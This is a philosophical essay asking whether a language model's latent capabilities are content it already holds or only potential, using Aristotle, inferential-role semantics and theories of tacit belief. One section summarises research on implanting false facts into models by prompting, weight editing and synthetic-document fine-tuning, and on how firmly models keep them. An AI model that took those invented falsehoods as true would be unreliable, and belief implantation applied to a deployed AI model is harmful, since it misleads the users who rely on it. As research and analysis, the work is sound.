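# Whether Latent Capabilities in Neural Models Are Content They Hold or Only Potential

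## The question, and three senses of "potential"

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It may fail a question asked directly but answer it when someone rewords the question, gives the model room to write out its working, asks a thousand times, or trains the model a little more. A latent capability is one that a model does not show under a plain prompt (the question put directly, with no examples, special wording, tools or room for written steps) but does show under some other condition. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show what it can do. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that different ways of prompting, steering or retraining a model can expose different fractions of its latent behavior.

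Calling a capability "latent" may mean that the model already had the answer, or the means of reaching it, and that the plain prompt failed to bring it out. Or it may mean only that the model could come to have it, as a child who speaks no Greek could come to speak Greek. Writers on the subject often pick one sense just by their choice of verb. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined three models whose ordinary stories and solutions tended to keep to normal cause and effect, but which produced non-causal content, such as supernatural events, when a prompt explicitly asked for it (completion rates ran from 80 to 87 percent). The paper warns that its procedure has limits as a general measure of capability. But better counting would not settle which sense applies, and calling the content "learned" already implies that the model had it before anyone asked.

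### How a language model arrives at an answer

Stating the question precisely requires some technical background. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple interconnected units, where each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

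The input is the prompt, which the model handles as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). One run of the network from input to next token is a forward pass. What comes out of it is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" might get the highest probability. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer sequence. Its earlier output therefore becomes part of its next input, which is one reason written steps can matter. Millière and Buckner report that models that write out intermediate steps can solve some serial problems that no single forward pass can.

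A program can choose the next token by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt, even though the weights don't change between draws. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before. An answer with a probability of 0.003 will appear about three times in a thousand draws.

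Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it, for instance, to turn a network that only continues text into one that answers questions. It can also teach a model a new subject, or change its habits while apparently teaching it little.

### Four models and one number

An invented example will keep the issues apart. Someone asks four models, under a plain prompt, for the largest prime factor of 4,641. The answer is 17, since 4,641 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 17. All four normally give a wrong answer. Each of them succeeds under some other condition:

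| Model | When it names 17 |
|---|---|
| A | Whenever it may write out steps |
| B | In 3 of 1,000 samples |
| C | After fine-tuning on twenty examples from another subject |
| D | After training on thousands of worked factorizations |

The cases differ in whether the weights change and in how much information relevant to factoring the new condition supplies, and these two differences are easy to confuse. The weights change in C and D but not in A and B. Model D gets thousands of demonstrations of factoring, the task it had failed. If Model C's twenty examples are, say, questions about French history with short correct answers, its weights change even though nothing in its training material is about factoring.

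### Content, and beliefs not in use

What would it mean for one of these models to have had the answer all along? Philosophers start from the proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. Belief, hope, doubt and fear are all attitudes to propositions, so one person may fear exactly what another believes. The content of such a state is how it represents the world as being, and we state that content with a that-clause. Here the content in question is *that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641*.

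The example requires that a thinker can hold one piece of arithmetic as content and lack another. On one well-known view, however, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so on this view they are all the same proposition. Anyone who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore also believe that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641, and all four models would hold that content as soon as they held any arithmetic. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds view, replies that a mathematical belief is really a belief that a given sentence expresses a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers follow him.

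A person can believe something without thinking of it. Suppose that Harry finds plaid ties hideous but rarely thinks about it. When he does, his belief is *occurrent*. The rest of the time he still has it as a *standing* belief. Many authors say "dispositional belief", but "standing" is safer because someone can be disposed to form a belief on considering a question without already having it. On a common picture, a standing belief is a representation stored in memory that becomes occurrent when the believer retrieves it. But people also seem to have tacit beliefs, whose contents merely follow from what they have stored.

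Standing beliefs are like other standing facts about people and things. Even while Corina is asleep, it is true of her that she runs a six-minute mile. For this to be true, she must be able to run one under some conditions, but that requirement is too weak on its own, because almost any healthy young adult would meet it if a year of coaching counts as a condition. So it is not enough that a model would name 17 under *some* condition. We have to say which conditions count, and most of the trouble over latent capabilities comes from deciding this.

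Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to neural networks, suggesting that occurrent attitudes would be encoded in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. This gives us a place to look for a model's standing contents but doesn't identify them, because the weights also include whatever makes a model quick to learn things it does not yet know. Model D's weights before its training, for example, were a good enough starting point for learning to factor, but that alone hardly shows that they encoded any facts about factors.

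Chalmers thinks that talk of content need not assume that models have minds. He speaks of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which a system can have if it represents things as being a certain way or aims at making them so; even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature. "Held content" can have a similarly modest sense, as content that a system already has, whether or not it is using it now. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) adds behavioral support, finding that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behavior well. The paper leaves open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. However, a latent capability is a case in which a model's answers shift from one prompt to another, and Millière and Buckner attribute to Goldstein and Levinstein the worry that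 such shifts count against the model having stable belief-like states.

### Aristotle's three levels

The difference between having knowledge and using it is an old topic. *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics* (de Haas, 2018) recounts how Plato compared pieces of knowledge to birds in an aviary. Someone who keeps birds there has them in one sense, but in another sense mastery means catching the right bird when it is needed.

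Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, works with three levels. The fullest statement is in the fifth chapter of the second book, which the online collection Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces in J. A. Smith's translation. The chapter is about perception, and Aristotle brings in knowledge to explain what kind of change perceiving is. There are, he says, three ways to be "a knower":

1. A person may be a knower only in that human beings are the kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. This person could learn grammar.
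2. Another person knows grammar but is not using it at the moment.
3. A third is using it now, and actually knows, for instance, "this A".

Burnyeat (2002), in *De Anima II 5*, points out that "grammar" ordinarily meant just being able to read and write, so the person who knows "this A" is recognizing a letter on the page or forming one.

A person who could learn to read and a reader whose book is closed are both potential knowers, so the word "potential" alone does not distinguish them. They differ in how they come to actual knowing. The learner needs instruction, which changes him from one state to its opposite. The reader already possesses knowledge and can exercise it at will if nothing external prevents him. Aristotle denies that moving from possession to exercise is an alteration in the usual sense, since a builder is not altered when he builds a house. He adds that whatever brings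 a person from possession to exercise "ought not to be called teaching but something else". He also observes that a boy and a grown man are both potentially generals, but in different senses.

Later commentators called the capacity to learn "first potentiality", possessed knowledge "second potentiality" or "first actuality", and knowledge in use "second actuality". Burnyeat notes that only "first actuality" is Aristotle's own label, and that it comes from a different chapter. De Haas is warier of the numbering and asks what happens to it if the process has more stages, which is a reasonable question to ask about machines. He discusses a case of Aristotle's that already strains the scheme. A seed is potentially alive, and more so than a stone, but it needs further changes and the right surroundings before it shows any life, whereas possessed knowledge needs no such changes.

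In these terms, the dispute is whether a latent capability belongs to the first level or the second. A model that fails the plain prompt may be like the person who has yet to learn to read, or like the reader with the closed book.

One of Aristotle's marks of possession needs care when applied to a language model. He says that a person who has knowledge can exercise it at will, but a model does nothing until it is prompted. In the same chapter, however, he gives a newborn animal's power of sight the same status as knowledge already possessed. He does so even though an animal cannot see at will, because there must be something outside it to see. So on his account, something that needs an outside trigger can still be a possessor rather than a learner.

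The other mark is the absence of alteration. Prompting and sampling leave the weights alone and fine-tuning changes them, but that difference alone doesn't show whether a capability was already there. A prompt can carry information. If someone writes "4,641 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 17" into the prompt and the model then names 17, no weight has changed, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had the answer beforehand. Conversely, Model C's weights change under examples that carry no information about factoring. Counting whatever a prompt brings out as already there, and whatever needs fine-tuning as not, might still give the right result in many cases, but it needs an argument.

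### Holding a content and having a capability

Two questions have been treated together. The first is whether a model holds a content, such as that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641. The second is whether it has a capability, such as being able to find the largest prime factor of a number of about that size. People can easily have one without the other. Someone may remember the fact about 4,641 from a printed table and have no idea how to factor 4,655, while a good arithmetician may have no view about 4,641 until she works it out.

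Gilbert Ryle drew a related contrast between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Knowledge-that is plausibly a kind of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, knowledge-how does not look like one unless people have a great many beliefs about minute details of procedure. However, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have argued influentially that know-how is a form of knowledge-that. If they are right, having a capability means holding content about how to do the thing. If they are wrong, a test that establishes the capability may establish nothing about content, and we need a separate account of what it takes to be able to do something.

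The two questions arise together in language models because the evidence for both is usually the same text. When a model writes "17", it performs a task and apparently states a fact. The output alone does not reveal whether the model retrieved the fact, computed it, or produced it by chance. Looking at where the answer is stored doesn't help either, at least at this level of description, because a remembered fact and a learned procedure would both be in the weights. Millière and Buckner make the general point by distinguishing performance from competence. A success is only defeasible evidence of competence, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and a failure may be due to some auxiliary factor unrelated to the capacity under test.

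Both questions therefore arise for each of the four models. For Model A, the first is whether it was able to factor 4,641 when it failed the plain prompt. The second is whether it held, before it wrote a single step, that 17 is the number's largest prime factor. Showing that Model A had the ability would not by itself show that it held this content.

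## How inferential role gives a state its content

Whether Model A held the content that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641 depends on what gives a state one content rather than another. According to inferential role semantics, a state gets its content from the pattern of inferences it enters into. (Many philosophers call this "conceptual role semantics", especially when they include a state's links to perception and action.) The theory bears on latent capabilities because it implies that what a thinker already thinks depends partly on inferences she has not drawn. It does not follow that she already believes the conclusions of those inferences, though it is natural to think so.

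### The role of "vixen"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates the theory with the concept *vixen*. To have thoughts involving this concept, a person must be prepared to make moves like these:

- from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen"
- from "x is a vixen" to "x is a mammal"

The first move leads to a thought about vixens, and the second starts from one. Suppose that a scientist finds a recurring state in someone's brain, calls it V, and wants to know what it represents. She can't find out by examining V alone, just as she couldn't learn what a foreign word means by examining its ink. So she looks at what leads to V and what V leads to. She finds that the person enters V when he learns that an animal is a fox and is female, and that from V he concludes that it is a mammal and might have cubs. V then plays the role of the thought *that this is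 a vixen*. If he entered V just as readily on learning that the fox was male, V would look more like the thought *that this is a fox*.

People draw inferences between whole thoughts or sentences, so a single concept gets its role indirectly. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, represents a sentence's role as a pair of sets, the inferences to the sentence and the inferences from it. A word's role is then the set of the roles of all the sentences that contain it.

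The theory appeals partly because it distinguishes contents that a theory based only on reference would treat as the same. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet someone who knows both expressions may accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The theory also explains what a device that merely beeps at red things lacks. To grasp *red*, one has to know that a red thing is colored and isn't blue.

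Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, stresses that a thought's role includes possible uses as well as actual ones. It covers the effects the thought has and those it would have had if the thinker's surroundings or other thoughts had been different. Suppose that Mara looks into her garden and thinks *that's a vixen*, but the telephone rings and distracts her before the thought leads to anything. Many idle thoughts about other things also lead to nothing. On the output side, her thought differs from these only in what would have followed if the telephone had not rung. So a potential that Mara never exercises helps give her thought its actual content.

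### Dispositions or norms

Philosophers disagree about what makes up an inferential role. Naturalists define it by what thinkers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some of them count the transitions a person regularly makes, while others count those she is disposed to make in actual and counterfactual circumstances. Normativists hold that a role consists of the transitions a thinker ought to make, or may make. Suppose Mara, when tired, tends to go from "it's a vixen" to "it's a male". A dispositional theory needs a reason to exclude that tendency from the role, whereas a normative theory already excludes it because the inference is a mistake.

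The best-known normative version is Robert Brandom's, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) summarizes it and applies it to language models. Brandom starts from what he calls material inferences, such as the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", which speakers treat as good without adding the premise that all apples are fruit. He treats assertion as a move in a game-like social practice, in which each speaker keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Someone who says that there is a vixen in the garden is committed to there being a mammal in the garden, even if the word "mammal" never crosses his mind, and other speakers may hold him to it. Brandom rejects dispositional theories because they may leave no room for the difference between what people do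 and what they ought to do.

### From a role to a belief

Let p be what Mara believes, that there is a vixen in the garden, and let q be some conclusion that she would draw from it. The tempting argument runs:

1. Mara believes that p.
2. Her state counts as the belief that p partly because she is disposed to infer q from p.
3. Therefore Mara is disposed to infer q from p.
4. Therefore Mara already believes that q.

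Line 3 follows from line 2, but line 4 does not follow from line 3. To infer q from p is to come to believe q on the basis of p. A disposition to make that inference is a disposition to acquire a belief, and a person can have the disposition without having the belief, just as a dry lump of sugar is soluble without having dissolved. Mara might not acquire the belief even when she notices that p leads to q, because she may find q so implausible that she gives up p.

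A thought's inferential role also includes inferences that depend on further information. If Mara learned that it was April and that the vixen was carrying food, she would conclude that it had cubs nearby. If a neighbor told her that a vet had spayed the animal years ago, she would conclude that it had none. Both dispositions belong to the role of her thought, since both are ways it would combine with other thoughts. If every conclusion in the role were already a belief, Mara would now believe both that the vixen has cubs and that it has none.

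A defender of the argument might limit it to inferences that need no further information, such as the one from "vixen" to "female", but these inferences form chains. If Mara's belief that p brings with it the belief that q, and the belief that q has its content partly because she is disposed to infer r, then she also believes r, and so on to the end of every chain. These chains are very long in arithmetic. Dividing 4,641 by 3, then by 7, then by 13 takes only elementary steps, and a thinker who wasn't disposed to take such steps would hardly have the concept of division. On this argument, all four models in the earlier example would hold that 17 is the largest prime factor as soon as they understood the question.

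It seems odd to say that Mara believes there is a vixen in her garden but has no belief that it is female. Perhaps she does have that belief. If so, the explanation has to come from a theory of belief rather than a theory of content. For example, people might tacitly believe whatever they could derive quickly enough.

Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, identifies a closely related mistake, which is to conclude that an inference must be valid because it helps give words their meanings. Suppose that the inference from "rattling" to "dangerous" is part of what gives those words their meanings. The theory then requires only that a person be prepared to make the inference in order to mean by the words what they in fact mean. At most she has to regard it as valid, and she could be wrong. For the same reason, the theory can require her to be ready to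 draw a conclusion without requiring that she has drawn it.

### What commitment restores

Brandom's version lets us repair the last line. If the inference from p to q is proper, anyone who asserts p is committed to q, whether or not she ever draws the inference. Brandom noted that we use "believe" both for what a person is ready to acknowledge and for what follows from it, whether or not she accepts it. In the second sense, Mara does believe that q.

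That sense is too broad to distinguish the models, however. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. If the four models can undertake commitments at all, and all of them accept the multiplication table and the usual rules, then all of them are committed to the claim that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641, even Model D before it has seen any worked examples. These commitments explain why the models' wrong answers are mistakes by their own standards, but we can't use them to determine which models had the right answer available, because a thinker can have a commitment that makes no difference to anything she says or does.

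### Which inferences count

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that the theory gives no way to determine which of a thinker's inferences belong to the role. Someone who understands the word "dog" is prepared to infer that Rover is an animal if he is a dog. She will also infer that he probably barks, that the mail carrier should watch out, and much else that depends on her opinions about dogs. If some of these inferences count, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude the rest. If all of them count, the content of each belief depends on its connections with all the others, a view called holism.

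Block uses rattling snakes to illustrate a problem with the view that all inferences count toward meaning. One person infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and another does not. On this view, the two mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", so they aren't really disagreeing when one says that rattling snakes are dangerous and the other denies it. A person also can't change her mind, because the sentence she now rejects differs in meaning from the one she used to accept.

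Strict holism would be just as awkward for latent capabilities, because fine-tuning almost always alters some of a model's inferences and would therefore alter all of its contents. The answer Model C gives after its twenty questions about French history could not express anything the model held before. Holism would therefore rule out in advance that training ever reveals content a model already has, for a reason unrelated to factoring.

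One way to avoid holism is to count only analytic inferences, whose validity rests on meaning alone, like the inference from "vixen" to "female". Fodor and Lepore think this option is unavailable, because almost everyone now agrees with W. V. Quine that there is no principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. They add that counting every inference conflicts with how phrases get their meanings. The meaning of "brown cow" depends only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and on how they combine, which is why people can understand phrases they have never met before. But someone who thinks brown cows are especially dangerous infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" and not from "brown" or "cow" alone. Because the phrase's inferential role is not determined by its parts in the way its meaning is, Fodor and Lepore conclude that its meaning cannot be its inferential role.

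Block replies that the role of "snake" can include the inference to "dangerous if rattling", and likewise for cows. The roles of the parts then determine the role of the whole, and only the old worry about holism remains. He thinks analytic inferences would not have been enough anyway. Cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, but truths of this form don't distinguish cats from dogs. In his encyclopedia entry, Block mentions a milder holism on which two people's meanings need only be sufficiently similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes what it should explain, because we can't count the inferences two people share without already knowing that their concepts match.

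Boghossian takes the other course and holds that only a limited set of inferences fixes a word's meaning. These inferences need not be analytic. Perhaps no one means *dog* by "dog" unless she is prepared to infer "animal", but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid, let alone valid by meaning alone. He also argues that Fodor and Lepore cannot do without analytic inferences. They believe that there are definite facts about what words mean, so they must accept facts about which words mean the same, and if any two words do, substituting one for the other gives an analytic inference. But he concedes that nobody has come close to saying which inferences belong to the limited set.

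That is a serious gap in a theory of what content is. It matters less to someone testing whether a model has learned a particular fact, because they can choose inferences that would come out differently if the model had learned a rival one instead.

### Errors and very large numbers

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raised a separate difficulty for dispositions. In Block's version, one person says by mistake that 57 + 65 = 5. Another says the same thing correctly, because by "+" he means a function that agrees with addition except for this pair of numbers, where its value is 5. The difficulty is to explain why only one of them is wrong when both give the same answer. People are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right. Also, some numbers are so long that nobody could live long enough to read them, so nobody is disposed to give their sum, yet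 "+" means addition for those numbers too.

Some philosophers distinguish meaning one function from meaning another by how people would correct themselves, but two people might share even these dispositions and still mean different functions. Others idealize. Physicists state the law of free fall as if there were no friction, and a theory of content might similarly describe what a thinker would infer if nothing interfered. This helps with mistakes and with numbers too long for the thinker to work through. A finite thing can also have an unlimited number of dispositions. A glass, for example, would break if struck at any of endlessly many points and angles.

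*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes another proposal, from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, that inference requires a rule built into the mind's architecture. Such a rule describes the transitions the mind would make without performance errors, so a mind can have the rule and still follow it only occasionally. A system may also behave in line with a rule that is not built into it.

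Idealization needs limits to separate held content from potential. Removing fatigue or distraction leaves a thinker with the inferences she already had, whereas a year of lessons, like the year of coaching in the running example, gives her new ones. Room to write out steps, which Model A needs, is harder to classify because it supplies no facts about factoring but does more than remove a distraction.

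### Do language models have inferential roles?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that we should look to conceptual role for meaning in these models. A model trained only on text has never seen a fox, but that need not matter if meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another. On their view, it also follows that we have to examine these relations to learn what a model's states mean, and can't determine it from the model's architecture or training objective.

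Many defenders of conceptual roles would say that this gives only part of meaning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines a teenager and her exact duplicate on a distant twin of the Earth. Both think "Michael Jackson struts", but one is thinking of Michael Jackson and the other of a lookalike on her own planet. Their thoughts refer to different people but share what Block calls narrow meaning, which depends only on what is in the head. A model trained on text might have the narrow part of the meaning of *vixen*, while the connection to actual foxes might depend on something else, such as the people who wrote the text.

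Hartry Field's version of the theory, which Fodor and Lepore discuss, defines a thought's role by the probability the thinker would give it on the assumption of each other thought. This seems to suit language models because they also compute conditional probabilities, but theirs are for the next token, not for the truth of a proposition. For example, "The Earth is flat" may be a likely continuation of a text about medieval legends even though the sentence is false.

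Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's theory instead. They argue that a model picks up material inferences, such as the one from "apple" to "fruit", from patterns in its training text, without anyone programming in the rules of logic. It learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" by the same mechanism, which they take to weaken Fodor and Lepore's objection. This reply seems inadequate, because a model could learn two inferences in the same way without both contributing equally to its contents. If they do contribute equally, its contents are holistic and change with any fine-tuning.

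Arai and Tsugawa find the norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. They treat a poor rating as a sanction and hold that what counts as correct depends on the exchange between people and model. Yet they observe that if raters consistently marked down ethical answers, the model would probably begin to give unethical ones. The ratings explain what a model becomes disposed to say, but Brandom objected that dispositions don't settle what anyone ought to say. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other mismatches, including that Brandom deals in discrete propositions while a network computes with continuous vectors.

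Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models infer at all. They argue that models, if they think, only associate, moving from one representation to another in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. An association, unlike an inference, can be changed only by certain non-rational interventions, and they claim that this is true of every transition a language model makes. On a strict reading of "inference", a model with no inferences would have no inferential roles, and inferential-role theory would give its states no content. The objection matters less if "inference" is read more loosely. Fodor and Lepore, who attack the theory, provisionally count any disposition of one belief to cause another as inference, even a mere association. Cameron Buckner, whose account Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association.

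### Beliefs and isolated states

A state can carry information and still enter into too few inferences to be a belief. Stephen Stich made this point in a 1978 paper about what he called subdoxastic states, such as those the mind uses to process grammar. Suppose a woman's language faculty contains a grammatical rule, r, and she believes that if r is a rule of her language, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the information in her language faculty does not combine with that belief. If she *believed* that r was a rule, she would probably draw the conclusion. Beliefs can combine with almost any other beliefs, while the information in her language faculty is available for little except producing and understanding sentences.

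A model might likewise write "17" in response to one wording of a prompt and never use the fact anywhere else, much as models that learn a statement in one direction often cannot answer the reverse question. Stich's contrast suggests testing how many other tasks the fact affects. Such integration comes in degrees, since people too sometimes fail to combine two of their beliefs.

### How far an implanted fact spreads

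Experimenters can run this test by implanting a false fact in a model, because conclusions drawn from a falsehood are easy to recognize. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model, checked only whether the model recalled the new fact and drew simple logical consequences from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these consequences in 2023 under the name "ripple effects". If an edit gives a man a new daughter, for example, the model should also say that his son has a new sister. Cohen's team found that the editing methods of the time often failed to make such changes consistently.

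Slocum and colleagues looked for more distant consequences. They used 24 false facts and, in the main experiments, implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta. Some were plausible claims about recent events. Others were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, or "egregious" ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

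- **Prompting.** They wrote the fact into the instructions that precede a conversation, using the most effective of 20 versions.
- **Mechanistic editing.** A method called AlphaEdit alters the weights directly so that a subject leads to a new object, for instance so that the best temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

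The researchers tested generality with tasks that involved each fact indirectly. For the false baking temperature, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Prompting and document training both got models to apply the implanted facts in these tasks, though less successfully when the facts were egregious. Mechanistic editing often produced one consequence of a fact but not the others.

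When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregious. In one test, the model was told that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. In a different model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking had a negligible effect on whether it rejected six implanted facts.

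A prompted model, then, could draw many of the same conclusions from a premise that it would drop under pressure. People do this when they reason from a supposition or play a part. Supposing that cakes bake at 450°F has the same content as believing it, and leads to many of the same thoughts. So a fact's influence on many of a model's answers is good evidence that the model is using the content, but weaker evidence that the model believes it.

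The researchers also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. Greater variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on the indirect tests. Two models can therefore repeat a sentence equally well although it plays a much smaller role in one model's inferences. Some of the apparent inferences may be closer to recall, however, because the documents came from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and this description included some of the fact's implications.

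Integration could also be patchy. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The law enters into far more inferences than Stich's grammatical rule does, but fewer than a settled belief would.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt have the same effect as training on documents. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked slot before it. Then they filled the slot with a false fact the model had never trained on. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the slot or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts,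 and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from, which counts as a failure, so its low score does not mean that it could not reason from the fact. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up its new facts more readily than models trained on documents about those facts.

This model did not hold a new fact before someone put it in the slot. Training made the model ready to accept whatever appeared there and reason from it, and the belief rate measures that readiness. Similarly, a model that has learned the false baking temperature will work out a figure for the bakery's maintenance budget when asked. This is evidence that the temperature plays the right role in the model's reasoning, but not that the model had a budget figure before the question.

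## Standing beliefs and conclusions not yet drawn

The model with the false baking temperature probably had no figure for the bakery's budget until someone asked for one. Yet people seem to believe many things they have never thought about. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and fewer than 16,423,300.6. She would agree to any of these if asked, would be surprised if one turned out to be false, and relies on them when she acts. If they are all beliefs, she has infinitely many about one fridge, and it is hard to see how she could store each of them separately.

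This is a problem for representationalists, who hold that believing something normally means having a stored representation with that content. Setting aside the large numbers doesn't help them much. Cynthia's beliefs about her beer might vary by nine variables, such as location, price, brand and quantity. If each had ten possible values, there would be 10⁹ closely related beliefs. Storing even 1 percent of them would require ten million representations for this small set of facts.

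### Swift derivability

The usual remedy is to divide beliefs into core and tacit ones. Suppose Cynthia stores the content *there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door*. This is a core belief. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that anything in the door is in the fridge. From these few contents she could quickly work out that the door holds fewer than five bottles, that there is beer in the fridge, and that some of it is cheap. These further beliefs are tacit. On this proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Dennett, the test for unstored beliefs is swift derivability:

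A person believes that p if she has stored p, or has stored contents from which she could swiftly derive p.

Hartry Field and William Lycan recognized that swiftness of derivation comes in degrees. Even if there is a sharp line between stored and unstored contents, there is no sharp line between what a person tacitly believes and what she could work out but does not believe. This is a minor problem, since most of our concepts have vague boundaries. A more serious problem is that some contents are very easy to derive and still don't seem to be beliefs.

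A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But Schwitzgebel objects that unless they often think about divisibility, they do not seem to believe this before doing the calculation. The same applies to 4,641, the number from the running example. Its digits add up to 15, so it is divisible by 3, but a reader who has known the rule since school probably had no belief about this until they added the digits.

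What Cynthia knows about her beer already affects what she expects and does, whereas the rule about digits has no effect on how she treats 112 until she applies it. She would be astonished if a guest told her that her fridge held 101 bottles. But if he told her that 112 was divisible by 3, she might nod and carry on, and might even try to divide 112 chairs equally among three rooms. Demanding more speed would not separate the two cases, because reading "16,423,300.6" and comparing it with four may take her as long as adding three digits.

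Schwitzgebel adds that if people believe whatever they can swiftly derive from their other beliefs, they may count as believing everything. Most people probably have some pair of conflicting beliefs, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction in a few steps. Someone could prove that the moon is made of cheese by supposing that it isn't, noting that two of their beliefs contradict each other, and rejecting the supposition. This objection seems weaker than the one about 112, because a representationalist can count only derivations that the person would actually make, and few people who notice a conflict in their beliefs about a train time would go on to derive anything about the moon. But that reply doesn't answer the objection about 112, since a person who knows the rule would make that derivation as soon as the question came up.

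### Audi's distinction

The case of 112 requires the distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one, which Robert Audi made in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). The two are easy to confuse because a person in either state will say yes when asked the question.

One of Audi's examples is that 98.124 is larger than 98. Most people would assent to this at once, even if they had never thought about 98.124. Their understanding of decimals made them ready to believe it, but they didn't necessarily believe it already. In another of his examples, a man talking too loudly over dinner can hear his own voice, and would realize at once that he was too loud if the thought crossed his mind. Until it does, he doesn't believe he is too loud, which is why he doesn't lower his voice. He could form the belief by attending to what he hears, without deriving it from anything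 he had stored. So a person can be disposed to believe something through perception as well as through inference.

Functionalists, who define a belief by its typical causes and effects, have reason to distinguish standing beliefs from conclusions not yet drawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one cause they commonly cite for a belief is reflection on premises from which it follows, so believing the premises is not enough to believe the conclusion.

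Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, draw the line differently from Audi. They describe dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement. They think that an ordinary adult knows, and so believes, many basic arithmetical truths she has never considered, and that she may well have infinitely many dispositional beliefs at once. They cite Peter Klein, who holds that justifying a claim requires an endless series of reasons. Klein answers the old objection that a finite mind can't contain infinitely many beliefs by saying that the reasons need not all be in mind at once. Rose and Schaffer agree that a finite mind can ground an infinite series of dispositional beliefs. But if "available" covers anything a person could quickly work out, their definition also counts 112 as a dispositional belief.

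Rose and Schaffer's main example separates storage from access. Kate has memorized the date of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" with the feeling that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer say she believed throughout that the queen died in 1603, and that her panic was a mask, a condition that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. They argue that the date was still in her memory and that it was presumably no accident she wrote the right one. She might well recall it without trouble later that day.

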